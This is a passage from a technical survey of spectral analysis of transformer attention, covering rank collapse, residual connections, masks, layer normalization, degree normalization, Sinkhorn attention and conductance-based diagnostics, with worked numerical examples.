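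Dong and colleagues tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each. Without residual connections, the remainder (the part of the representation that differs between tokens) fell rapidly in both trained and untrained versions. With the connections, the models didn't collapse. The result for trained models without them is hard to interpret because removing the connections also gives the MLPs inputs unlike those they were trained on, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

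They attribute this protection to residual connections, which let information skip any layer. A network with six layers of two heads has 64 routes that pass through a head in every layer, 12 that pass through just one head, and one that skips attention entirely and so preserves the original differences between tokens. When they isolated routes of different lengths in small trained models, routes through a single head scored above 0.8 on a memorization task, while long routes did little better than guessing.

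A second line of work describes the same process in terms of signal processing. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) proves that every softmax attention matrix is a low-pass filter, meaning that it removes high frequencies and keeps low ones. The proof doesn't depend on how the model computes the scores, and it extends to products of different layers' matrices. "Low frequency" here means only the mean over all tokens, and any deviation from the mean counts as high frequency. The result concerns the limit of many applications, so a single layer can still increase the deviations, as in the four-token example. Recent work on transformers for graph data, such as *ParaFormer* (2025), still uses this description.

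### Residual connections and value matrices

The low-pass theorem covers the attention matrix alone, but its discoverers argued that vision transformers still lose high frequencies with depth when the other components are present. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that this is not inevitable. They study a layer with a residual connection,

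$$X_{\text{new}} = X + AXH$$

where $H$ combines the value and output weights. If every layer is the same, each part of the signal grows or shrinks by a factor of $1 + \lambda_H \lambda_A$ per layer, where $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_A$ are eigenvalues of $H$ and $A$. Collapse then depends on the value weights as much as on the attention.

The two-token example shows the effect when $H$ is a single number. With $H = 0.5$, each layer multiplies the common part by 1.5 and the difference by 1.25. The difference grows in absolute terms but shrinks relative to the common part, so the tokens become proportionally more alike. With $H = -0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and 0.75, so the common part shrinks faster than the difference. After five layers, the tokens that started at 10 and 20 have opposite signs, with values of about −0.10 and 2.27.

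Dovonon and colleagues distinguish three meanings of oversmoothing: the token vectors become equal, the angles between them go to zero, or their matrix approaches rank one. When the largest eigenvalue of $A$ dominates, all three occur. When the smallest dominates, as in the example with $H = -0.5$, only the third occurs, since the token vectors lie along one line but at different points. The proof assumes identical layers without MLPs or normalization, and that every attention weight is positive, which excludes causal masks.

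Their measurements on complete trained models were mixed. In four vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the tokens became smoother with depth by all three measures, although the rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. The tokens became less smooth in a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR, and alternated between more and less smooth in a version of BERT. Trained transformers can therefore smooth their tokens, but depth alone isn't enough to cause this.

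### Masks and layer normalization

Causal masks needed a different proof, because the argument of Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, treat the mask as a directed graph and look for a *center node*, a token whose information can reach all others directly or through intermediate tokens. In a causal mask this is the first token. If a center node exists and the weights stay bounded, attention alone still leads to exponential collapse, with the distance from the mean after $t$ layers at most

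$$C_0\,(1 - \epsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

Here $C_0$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the permitted attention weights, and $r$ is the number of steps the center node needs to reach the furthest token. With $\epsilon = 0.3$, the bound is multiplied by 0.7 per layer if $r = 1$, but by 0.991 if $r = 3$. Masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens permit slower collapse because they have a larger $r$. Sharper attention also permits slower collapse because it makes $\epsilon$ smaller.

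Layer normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard length. Dong and colleagues had concluded that it plays no role in collapse, since the value weights could absorb the rescaling. Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. The value weights act in the same way on every token, so they can't absorb a scaling factor that differs from token to token.

Normalization doesn't always help. With orthogonal value matrices (which rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them), tokens still converge to a single point under fairly mild conditions. But Wu and colleagues construct a case where they don't. It has two tokens under a causal mask, and the second always divides its attention equally between them. The value matrix is

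$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & w \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w > 1$$

When $w = 2$ and the first token has settled at (0, 1), a second token at (−0.6, −0.8) moves to about (−0.51, −0.86) after one layer and then settles near (−0.5, −0.87), on the other side of the origin. There, the value matrix adds just enough in one direction to cancel the pull of the first token, and normalization restores the length lost in averaging. A generalization of this example shows that, for suitable weights, stable arrangements exist at every rank from one to full. Simulations suggest that typical inputs may rarely reach a particular arrangement.

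The experiments used 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens. In a BERT with only attention, tokens collapsed under all four masks tested, though more slowly under local ones. Adding layer normalization alone prevented this in the untrained model. In the pretrained model, normalization worked together with the other components. Complete pretrained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT largely kept their tokens at full rank through all layers, but the token vectors concentrated in a narrow range of directions. Tokens can therefore be highly similar and still be distinguishable.

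### Collapse in width

Everything so far concerns depth. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) identified a different effect, called rank collapse in *width*, which occurs within a single layer as the text gets longer. The paper starts from the same kind of random, unmasked head as Hayase and colleagues, with $T$ token vectors at right angles, but uses the simpler model with independent entries. This choice changes the edge of the spectrum, but not the edge's order of magnitude.

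In this model, one eigenvalue stays at 1 while the others form a bulk that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The second singular value is about $2s/\sqrt{T}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the entries divided by their mean, both measured before the rows are scaled to sum to 1. With $s = 1$, the second singular value is about 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.02 for 10,000. The gap therefore widens as the text gets longer, even without any training.

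Nait Saada and colleagues measure the consequence with the *stable rank*, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. They prove that the stable rank of $XX^\top$, where $X$ now holds the layer's outputs, tends to 1 as $T$ grows. The theorem gives a rate of $1/T^3$, which looks too fast because the largest singular value of $X$ grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the others stay bounded. That gives the same limit, but at a rate of about $1/T$.

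They describe this as tokens converging to a single point, but a short calculation on their model suggests something weaker. The inner product of two tokens' outputs is on average proportional to an entry of $AA^\top$. These entries are about $(1 + s^2)/T$ on the diagonal and $1/T$ elsewhere, so the cosine similarity between two different tokens is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + s^2}$$

For $s = 1$ this is 0.5 regardless of text length, so each token keeps a substantial individual component. The stable rank still falls to 1 because the shared component adds up across all $T$ tokens, while the individual components point in many different directions.

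The proposed remedy subtracts the outlier by replacing $A$ with $A - J$. The stable rank then grows in proportion to $T$ instead of falling to 1. The remedy also limits gradient growth. In the attention-only stack of $L$ layers, the squared gradients grow at least as fast as $T^{L-1}$ without the change, but only linearly with the vector size after it.

Subtracting $J$ means subtracting the unweighted mean of the value vectors from every token's output. In the two-token example, this changes the first layer's output from (11, 16) to (−4, 1), and the difference is 5 in both cases. In a linear stack with given attention matrices, the differences between tokens are the same with or without the subtraction, regardless of the number of layers. The subtraction removes what tokens have in common but does not restore the differences that averaging has already reduced. It can still matter in a full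 model, where normalization rescales what remains. The method would need to be adapted for causal models, since subtracting $1/T$ from every entry would give future tokens a weight of $-1/T$.

The experiments confirmed the main predictions in untrained encoders of the BERT family. The gap appeared even with real sentences, whose token vectors aren't at right angles. Stable rank fell towards 1 as inputs grew longer, even in layers with normalization and residual connections, and removing the outlier reversed this. Removing it also slowed collapse in depth but didn't stop it. That collapse persisted even when every token attended only to itself, because multiplying many random value matrices also favours a few directions. Deeper layers had additional outliers, but removing those as well made little further difference.

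These results apply at initialization, and Nait Saada and colleagues don't analyze training dynamics. They suggest that their analysis may explain the success of some trained architectures, such as the Differential Transformer, which subtracts one softmax matrix from another. This interpretation is plausible but doesn't test the analysis, especially as trained heads with a strong sink don't fit the random model.

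### Laplacian heads

Most of this work treats smoothing as a defect. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, argue that some smoothing is useful and give the model a direct way to control it. In some heads, they replace $A$ with $I - A$, which adds no parameters. The resulting *Laplacian head* computes the difference between each token and its attention-weighted average. The name comes from the graph Laplacian, although $A$ is directed here.

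The all-ones vector has eigenvalue 0 under $I - A$, and every other eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$ becomes $1 - \lambda$. In the two-token example, the head turns (10, 20) into (−1, 4). Adding this to the original values through the residual connection gives (9, 24) and spreads the tokens apart. Subtracting it gives (11, 16), the same as ordinary averaging. The learned weights determine the sign and size of the change, but the weighted average stays at 12 either way. An ordinary head with a residual connection would also change this common part.

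Zhang and Papyan trained models with different numbers of Laplacian heads per layer and otherwise identical training recipes:

| Test | No Laplacian heads | Best number | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% (3 of 12) | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 75.12% | 77.04% (12 of 12) | 77.04% |
| ImageNet accuracy, self-supervised | 72.08% | 73.34% (3 of 6) | 72.94% |
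| ADE20K image segmentation (overlap) | 30.27% | 32.11% (3 of 6) | 30.04% |
| Language model, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.6850 | 0.6790 (15 of 15) | 0.6790 |

The language model in the last row has 1.45 billion parameters and improved by just under 0.9%. Models with 135 million and 477 million parameters improved by about 0.4% and 0.7%, so the benefit didn't disappear with size over this range. All three models are small by current standards, and the largest was trained on fewer than 17 billion tokens.

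More surprisingly, the better models were usually smoother. In the ImageNet classifiers, similarity between an image's tokens rose more steeply with depth as the number of Laplacian heads increased. Similarity stayed low throughout the ordinary model, unlike in the ImageNet models that Dovonon and colleagues measured, so the amount of smoothing may depend on the training recipe as well as the architecture. In the language models, fewer directions accounted for 99% of the variance among a text's tokens.

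For image classification this makes sense, because all parts of an image share one label and the model loses little by making them alike. Tokens in a text usually have different next tokens, so a language model can't merge them completely and still predict well. In language models, the Laplacian heads made tokens with the same next token easier to separate from the rest. The experiments show that a trained model can become smoother and more accurate at the same time, so smoothness alone is not a measure of quality. They don't establish that smoothing caused the gains, since the new heads also change what the model can compute in a single layer.

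## Degree normalization

Softmax fixes the row sums of an attention matrix at 1 but leaves the column sums free, so a single sink column can account for almost all of the largest singular value, as it does in the three-token example. *Degree normalization* rescales a graph's matrix by its row sums, its column sums or both, so that heavily connected nodes don't dominate the spectrum. There are several ways to do this, and they give different spectra for the same head.

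### Row normalization

The simplest version divides each row by its sum. This has no effect on attention, because softmax has already done it.

*Multi-hop Attention Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Ying et al., 2020) describes a network in which the nodes of a graph attend to their neighbours and the attention then spreads over several steps. Since the rows of $A$ sum to 1, the paper uses $I - A$ as the normalized Laplacian. This is a valid row normalization, but it does not reduce the influence of a node that receives attention from across the graph.

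They also state that the eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, but that result is for symmetric matrices, and an asymmetric $A$ can have complex eigenvalues. For example, if three tokens each attend almost entirely to the next one in a circle, two eigenvalues of $I - A$ are close to $1.5 \pm 0.87i$. Complex numbers have no order from low to high, so Wang and colleagues' claim that spreading the attention suppresses high frequencies has no clear meaning in such cases.

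### Dividing by rows and columns

The *normalized operator* $M$ divides each entry of $A$ by the square root of its row sum times its column sum. The row sums are all 1, so only the column sums matter:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_j}}$$

where $c_j$ is the received attention of token $j$. For the three-token example,

$$M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.52 & 0.28 & 0 \\ 0.39 & 0.42 & 0.32 \end{pmatrix}$$

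Its singular values are 1, 0.42 and 0.14, compared with 1.44, 0.27 and 0.05 for $A$.

The largest singular value of $M$ is 1 for every attention matrix, provided that no column sum is zero. To see that it is at least 1, let $\sqrt{c}$ be the vector with entries $\sqrt{c_j}$. These entries cancel the division, so

$$M\sqrt{c} = A\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$$

The vectors $\sqrt{c}$ and $\mathbf{1}$ both have length $\sqrt{n}$, because the column sums add up to $n$. So there is a vector whose length $M$ preserves. It remains to show that $M$ lengthens no vector. For any $x$,

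$$\|Mx\|^2 = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{c_j}}\Big)^2 \le \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\frac{x_j^2}{c_j} = \sum_j x_j^2$$

The inequality holds because each row of $A$ takes a weighted average, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The last step holds because column $j$ sums to $c_j$.

With $M$, a strong sink or a long text no longer raises the largest singular value. The second singular value always lies between 0 and 1, which makes heads easier to compare. Dahlem and colleagues use this value to judge how easily the attention graph splits into two parts.

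### The normalized Laplacian

Another approach first averages $A$ with its transpose, which gives the symmetrized attention $W$. It then normalizes the Laplacian of $W$:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ contains the degrees of $W$. Each degree is the average of a token's row sum and column sum, or $(1 + c_i)/2$. In the example, the degrees are 1.7, 0.75 and 0.55. The eigenvalues of $L_{\text{norm}}$ are 0, 0.95 and 1.01, while those of the ordinary Laplacian $D - W$ are 0, 0.63 and 1.07.

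Garg (2024), in *Graph Transformers without Positional Encodings*, gives the usual reasons for preferring the normalized Laplacian. Its eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2, which makes it more numerically stable, and it counters the influence of high-degree nodes. Garg's graphs represent data such as molecules rather than attention matrices. He removes any edge directions before computing the Laplacian so that its eigenvalues stay real.

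For attention, this normalization is milder than the one in $M$. Every row sum is 1, so every degree in $W$ is at least 0.5. In the example, the largest degree is 3.1 times the smallest, whereas the largest column sum is 24 times the smallest. The degrees of $W$ also combine the attention a token gives and receives, while $M$ treats the two separately.

### Symmetric queries and keys

Some attention matrices have a symmetric counterpart without any averaging. Suppose a head has no mask and any two tokens give each other the same score, as happens when the head uses one learned matrix for both queries and keys. Let $K_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}}$ be the weights before normalization and $d_i$ the sum of row $i$ of $K$, so that $A_{ij} = K_{ij}/d_i$. Then the matrix

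$$N_{ij} = \frac{\sqrt{d_i}}{\sqrt{d_j}}\,A_{ij} = \frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}$$

is symmetric. $N$ and $A$ are *similar* matrices, which means that they describe the same transformation in different coordinates and have the same eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix are real, so those of $A$ are too. The corresponding Markov chain is *reversible*: once it has settled, a walker moves from $i$ to $j$ as often as from $j$ to $i$.

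The formula for $N$ resembles the one for $M$, but the two matrices are generally different. Take two tokens with

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which give

$$N \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.50 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.24 \\ 0.44 & 0.60 \end{pmatrix}$$

$N$ has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.3, like $A$. $M$ isn't symmetric, and its singular values are 1 and 0.31.

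$M$ and $N$ differ in their divisors. $N$ uses the stationary distribution of the chain, here (0.71, 0.29), which describes where a walker is after many steps. $M$ uses received attention, which, divided by $n$, is (0.65, 0.35), the walker's distribution after one step from a random start. $M$ and $N$ are the same only if all rows of $K$ have the same sum.

None of this helps with causal heads. The mask removes one direction of every pair of tokens, so the weights can't be symmetric unless each token attends only to itself. The stationary distribution normally puts all its mass on the first token, so the same normalization would divide by zero. $M$ doesn't have this problem as long as every token receives some attention, even if only from itself.

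### Sinkhorn attention

$M$ reduces the differences between columns but doesn't remove them. Its column sums are $\sqrt{c_j}$, which still range from 0.32 to 1.55 in the three-token example. A *doubly stochastic* matrix has non-negative entries, and its rows and columns all sum to 1. If $A$ is doubly stochastic, every $c_j$ is 1, so $M$ equals $A$.

Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021), in *Sinkformers*, built this property into the transformer itself. They replaced softmax with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a method from the 1960s that starts from the matrix $K$ of exponentials and repeats two steps:

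1. Divide each row by its sum.
2. Divide each column by its sum.

The first step of Sinkhorn's algorithm is softmax, so ordinary attention is the algorithm stopped after one step. Sander and colleagues found that three to five steps usually bring the attention matrix close to doubly stochastic. Each step takes about as long as a softmax, but training time was comparable to that of ordinary transformers because these steps aren't the slowest part of the computation.

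They also prove that Sinkhorn's algorithm gives the same result if every score $s_{ij}$ becomes $s_{ij} + f_i + g_j$, for any numbers $f_i$ and $g_j$. Softmax is unaffected only by the row terms $f_i$. A column term $g_j$ raises or lowers every token's score for token $j$, so under softmax a large one can turn that token into a sink.

The two-token example can show how the other methods compare. Adding 2.3 to both tokens' scores for the first token multiplies the first column of $K$ by 10. The received attention changes from (1.3, 0.7) to (1.88, 0.12), and the spectra change as follows:

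| Quantity | Original scores | Scores for first token raised |
|---|---|---|
| Second singular value of $A$ | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Second singular value of $M$ | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Second-smallest eigenvalue of $L_{\text{norm}}$ | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| Second singular value after Sinkhorn's algorithm | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The second singular value falls by 83% in $A$ and by 55% in $M$. $M$ therefore reduces the influence of a sink but does not eliminate it, even though its largest singular value stays at exactly 1. The normalized Laplacian also changes considerably.

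Sander and colleagues justify their method partly by observing that most column sums moved closer to 1 during ordinary training in a vision transformer, a translation model and a model for 3D shapes. This pattern doesn't hold in large language models with strong sinks. If the first of 1,000 tokens receives 80% of all attention, its column sum is 800 and the other columns average only 0.2.

Sinkformers were more accurate than ordinary transformers at classifying 3D shapes and images, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and translating German into English. They also have a theoretical advantage. Suppose the scores are symmetric and the value matrix is the negative of the combined query–key matrix. Then a very deep stack of Sinkhorn layers with residual connections moves the tokens in the direction that lowers a certain energy fastest. Sander and colleagues prove that softmax attention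 can't be described this way under the same assumptions.

### Sinkhorn attention and rank collapse

Sinkhorn attention gives every token the same total influence, so it might be expected to slow down rank collapse. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, examined this with a proof and with experiments. For one head without a residual connection, they show that the part $R$ of the representation that differs between tokens satisfies

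$$\|R_{\text{new}}\| \le \frac{\lambda\beta}{\sqrt{n\,d_{qk}}}\,\|R\|^3$$

where $\lambda$ is at most 1, and $\beta$ and $d_{qk}$ play the same roles as in the softmax bound of Dong and colleagues. The cube is the same too, so collapse can still be extremely fast.

The proof assumes that the scores are small. Sinkhorn's algorithm then gives approximately the uniform matrix $J$, whose entries are all $1/n$, plus $1/n$ times the scores with their row and column means subtracted. $J$ gives every token the same average, so only the second term affects the differences between tokens. The cube then arises as it does for softmax.

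Lapenna and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a collection of news articles and multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers. The product lost rank much more slowly with Sinkhorn attention than with softmax. Residual connections were still essential to prevent an early loss of rank. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit and covers attention with small scores and no other components.

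In a vision transformer trained on handwritten digits, softmax attention in the first layer focused on a few tokens, while Sinkhorn attention was more evenly spread. Lapenna and colleagues compare this to raising the softmax temperature, a common way to stop attention from becoming too concentrated during training. But a doubly stochastic matrix can also be concentrated. The identity matrix, which preserves all differences between tokens, is doubly stochastic, and so is the uniform matrix, which removes them.

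Lapenna and colleagues also note that the repeated steps can take a lot of computation, that researchers have to find the right number of steps by experiment, and that poor initialization can significantly harm performance. Two projects from 2025 avoid the iteration. Shahbazi and colleagues use sliced optimal transport, which replaces one large matching problem with many one-dimensional ones, and Born and colleagues generate doubly stochastic matrices with a quantum circuit.

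### Sinkhorn scaling under a causal mask

Causal attention presents a more basic obstacle, because the only lower triangular doubly stochastic matrix is the identity. The first token can attend only to itself, and its weight of 1 is the full sum allowed for the first column, so no other token can attend to it. The second token can then attend only to itself, and the same reasoning applies to every later token.

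Sinkhorn's algorithm therefore gradually removes all attention between tokens when applied to a causal head. In the three-token example, the tokens' weights on themselves start at (1, 0.2, 0.1). One more round of dividing by columns and then rows changes them to (1, 0.55, 0.54), and a second round changes them to (1, 0.69, 0.69). All the singular values approach 1.

This rules out full Sinkhorn scaling as a way to analyze causal language models. Stopping early leaves some attention between tokens, but the matrix's spectrum then depends on the number of rounds. Most published experiments with Sinkhorn attention avoid the problem because they involve classifying whole texts, images or shapes, which doesn't require a causal mask.

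### The degree theorem

Dahlem and colleagues prove a bound on how much the normalization in $M$ can change the second singular value. For a square attention matrix with positive column sums,

$$|\sigma_2(M) - \sigma_2(A)| \le \max_j \big|1 - \sqrt{c_j}\big| \le \sqrt{\kappa} - 1$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest column sum divided by the smallest. The proof treats $M$ as a modified version of $A$ and bounds the largest singular value of the difference $M - A$, using the same property of averages as the proof that $\sigma_1(M) = 1$. By a standard theorem of Weyl, no singular value can change by more than that.

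The bound is useful if all tokens receive similar amounts of attention. If the largest column sum is 10% above the smallest, $\sigma_2$ changes by less than 0.05. If all column sums are equal, it doesn't change.

Causal attention is usually far from this case. In the three-token example, $\kappa$ is 24, so the bound is about 3.90, while the actual change is 0.14. The middle expression is tighter, at 0.68, but it only guarantees that $\sigma_2(M)$ is at most 0.96, and $\sigma_2(M)$ can't exceed 1 in any case.

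The bound can be too loose to be useful even without a sink. Under uniform causal attention, where each token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, the first column sums to the harmonic number $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ and the last to $1/n$, so their ratio is $nH_n$. This ratio is 5.5 for three tokens and about 7,485 for 1,000 tokens, which gives a bound of about 85.5. A bound that large is uninformative because $\sigma_2(M)$ is at most 1 and $\sigma_2(A)$ is below 2.

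When the column sums are equal ($\kappa = 1$), normalization has little effect, but $\sigma_2$ can still take any value from 0 to 1. For example, the identity and uniform matrices both have $\kappa = 1$, but $\sigma_2$ is 1 for the identity matrix and 0 for the uniform matrix. A May 2026 version of the paper incorrectly states that the degrees fully account for the structure that $\sigma_2$ measures when $\kappa$ is close to 1.

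### Separating received attention from the rest

Dahlem and colleagues also measured how much of the signal in their diagnostics comes from received attention alone. The task was to distinguish hallucinated answers from factual ones. They report results as *AUROC*, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

This test compares each attention matrix with randomized versions of itself, called *degree-preserving nulls*, which keep the amount of attention each token receives but scramble the rest of the pattern. A diagnostic that depends only on received attention should not distinguish the real matrix from its nulls, whereas one that depends on which tokens attend to which still can.

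The two main diagnostics are an estimate of conductance, which is low when the graph has a bottleneck between two parts, and the second singular value of $M$. Measured relative to the nulls, the conductance estimate's AUROC fell to 0.51–0.57, close to chance, but the second singular value's stayed at 0.72–0.80. Conductance thus seems to have detected hallucinations mainly through which tokens received attention, while the second singular value also captured something about which tokens attended to them.

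A different set of nulls, which preserved the entropy of the attention (how spread out it is) instead of the received attention, supports this interpretation. Relative to these nulls, conductance still scored between 0.75 and 0.97 on HaluEval, a benchmark of factual and hallucinated answers, although differences in answer length inflate these scores. The loss of signal in the first test therefore comes specifically from holding received attention fixed.

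Dahlem and colleagues present the result for $\sigma_2$ as a prediction of the degree theorem, but an upper limit on the effect of normalization doesn't imply that any signal will survive a control. They also found a correlation of $-0.99$ between the two diagnostics across HaluEval answers in one small model, Pythia-160M, so it is surprising that the two behave so differently against the nulls. This may be because they vary by different amounts among the randomized matrices.

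### Raw and normalized spectra in forgery detection

Tabib, Tias and Tahmid (2026) directly compare raw and normalized spectra in *Spectral Forensics of Diffusion Attention Graphs for Copy-Move Forgery Detection*. They look for images in which someone has copied one region and pasted it elsewhere in the same image. They expect the copy to nearly duplicate part of the attention graph, which should shift the eigenvalues.

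Their method runs an image through the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 and takes the attention matrices from 16 layers. It symmetrizes each matrix to get $W$, then computes the eigenvalues of $W$ and of its normalized Laplacian. It measures how far each spectrum lies from a reference built from authentic images, so it needs no examples of forgeries.

On a benchmark of 5,128 images, the normalized Laplacian scored 0.057 higher in AUROC than the raw spectrum, but the best configuration reached only 0.606 (95% confidence interval 0.580 to 0.638), which is too low for a practical detector. On three other benchmarks, it reached 0.673, 0.752 and 0.774. Tabib and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of normalization varies between datasets.

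They attribute the advantage to normalization removing overall magnitude, which raw attention mixes up with connectivity. This can't be quite right for softmax attention, because its total weight is always $n$, and only the distribution of that total among the columns varies from image to image. Normalization probably helps because it reduces the effect of heavily attended image regions that have nothing to do with the forgery. If all tokens received equal attention, the two spectra would contain the same information, since each Laplacian eigenvalue would be 1 minus an eigenvalue of $W$.

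Stable Diffusion uses no causal mask in these layers, so the result is only weak evidence about language models. In language models, the mask itself makes the column sums unequal, so normalization also corrects for a token's position in the text.

### When received attention is the signal

Normalization is a disadvantage when studying how much attention tokens receive. As an invented example, two heads each attend over three tokens with no mask. In the first head, every token attends equally to all three. In the second, every token puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token and 0.01 on each of the others. The largest singular value of $A$ is 1 for the first head and 1.70 for the second, so it distinguishes the head with the attention sink. But the singular values of the normalized matrix $M$ are 1, 0 and 0 for both heads.

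The same can happen in hallucination detection. Dahlem and colleagues suggest that factual answers depend on access to a few heavily attended tokens, while hallucinated ones involve attention that is too diffuse or focused on the wrong tokens. If so, the column sums are part of the evidence, and a detector that uses only the singular values of $M$ may discard some of it. The near-chance conductance scores against degree-preserving nulls also indicate that the column sums are part of the evidence.

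The matrix $M$ still contains this information. Its input vector for the singular value 1 is proportional to $\sqrt{c}$, so squaring the entries gives the relative amounts of received attention. In the three-token example, this vector is (1.55, 0.71, 0.32), and its squared entries are 2.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Reporting the column sums alongside the spectrum of $M$ is simpler and also shows whether two heads differ in their sinks or in the rest of the pattern.

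### Columns close to zero

Dividing by column sums can cause numerical problems when a token receives almost no attention. Under a causal mask, this is most likely at the end of a text. The last token can receive attention only from itself, so if it puts a weight of $10^{-6}$ on itself, its column sum is also $10^{-6}$.

The methods differ in how much they magnify such a weight. In the normalized version of $W$ it becomes about $2 \times 10^{-6}$, because the token's degree is still about 0.5. In $M$ it becomes $10^{-3}$, a thousand times larger. Sinkhorn's algorithm raises the weight to 1 when it divides the column by its sum, so a value that may be little more than rounding error counts as much as the attention to any other token.

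The entries of $M$ stay bounded even when a column sum is small, because no entry of a column of $A$ can exceed the column's sum. $M_{ij}$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{A_{ij}}$, which is at most 1. However, $M$ is undefined if a column sums to exactly zero. This can happen through rounding, since the smallest positive number in a common 16-bit format is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

One remedy is to add a small constant to every column sum, but the largest singular value then drops slightly below 1. With a constant of 0.01, it lies between 0.995 and 1 in the three-token example. A cleaner solution is to leave out any column that sums to zero. Such a column contains no attention weight, and the proof that the largest singular value is 1 holds without it.

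## Conductance and the second singular value

The second singular value $\sigma_2$ of the normalized operator $M$ is close to 1 when the tokens fall into groups that draw on separate sources, and lower when the groups share sources. Making this precise requires a graph with two nodes for each token, unlike the one used so far.

### Queries on one side, keys on the other

In a *bipartite* graph, the nodes form two sets, and every edge joins a node in one set to a node in the other. An attention matrix can be represented as a bipartite graph by giving each token two nodes, a query node that attends and a key node that receives attention. An undirected edge of weight $A_{ij}$ joins query $i$ to key $j$. The three-token example has six nodes and six edges, one for each non-zero entry of $A$.

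Every query node has degree 1, and the degree of key $j$ is its received attention $c_j$. With the queries listed first, the weight matrix has $A$ in one corner, its transpose in the other, and zeros elsewhere. Dividing each entry by the square root of the product of its two nodes' degrees turns $A$ into $M$:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & M \\ M^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is called the *dilation* of $M$. It is symmetric even though $M$ isn't, and its eigenvalues are plus and minus the singular values of $M$. Each singular value $\sigma$ comes with two vectors that satisfy $Mv = \sigma u$ and $M^\top u = \sigma v$. Stacking them gives

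$$H\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} = \sigma\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H\begin{pmatrix} u \\ -v \end{pmatrix} = -\sigma\begin{pmatrix} u \\ -v \end{pmatrix}$$

so $n$ singular values account for all $2n$ eigenvalues. In the example they are ±1, ±0.42 and ±0.14. The normalized Laplacian of the bipartite graph is $I - H$, and its second-smallest eigenvalue is $1 - \sigma_2$, here 0.58. This is also the spectral gap between the two largest singular values of $M$.

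The method is older than transformers. *Bipartite Graph Partitioning and Data Clustering* (Zha, He and colleagues, 2001) put words on one side of a bipartite graph and documents on the other, and used the second singular vectors to sort both into topics at once. *Exploiting the Structure of Bipartite Graphs for Algebraic and Spectral Graph Theory* (2014) splits a network of artists and genres in the same way.

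Unlike words and documents, the queries and keys of an attention head are the same tokens in two roles. A token's query node and key node are joined directly only if the token attends to itself. Suppose every token after the first attends only to the token before it. The token graph is then a connected chain, but the bipartite graph is disconnected, because query 3 connects only to key 2, query 4 only to key 3, and so on. The bipartite graph therefore describes a single use of the head and leaves out routes that take several layers.

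### Conductance

A *cut* divides the nodes into a set $S$ and the rest, $\bar S$. Let $\text{cut}(S)$ be the total weight of the edges that cross between them, and let the volume $\text{vol}(S)$ be the sum of the degrees in $S$. The conductance of the cut is

$$\phi(S) = \frac{\text{cut}(S)}{\min(\text{vol}(S),\ \text{vol}(\bar S))}$$

and the conductance $\phi$ of the graph is the smallest value over all cuts. It is 0 if the graph is already in separate pieces, and it can't exceed 1.

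In the example, the cut after the first token puts query 1 and key 1 on one side. Queries 2 and 3 place weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on key 1, so the cut has weight 1.4. The volumes are 1 + 2.4 = 3.4 on the first side and 2.6 on the other, so the conductance of the cut is 1.4/2.6, or about 0.54.

Six nodes allow only 31 cuts, few enough to check every one. The cut that groups query 3 with keys 2 and 3 has the lowest conductance, 0.5: the crossing weight is 0.8 and the smaller side has volume 1.6. This cut separates the second token's query from its key, so the lowest-conductance cut doesn't have to follow the order of the text.

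The number of cuts roughly doubles with every extra node, and a text of 100 tokens has about $8 \times 10^{59}$ of them. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph. *Randomized SVD Approximations for Spectral Co-Clustering of Word-Document Matrices* (2026) uses singular vectors for the same reason.

### The Cheeger inequality

The *Cheeger inequality* links conductance, which is hard to compute, to the second singular value, which is easy:

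$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1 - \sigma_2 \le 2\phi$$

In the example the three terms are 0.125, 0.58 and 1.

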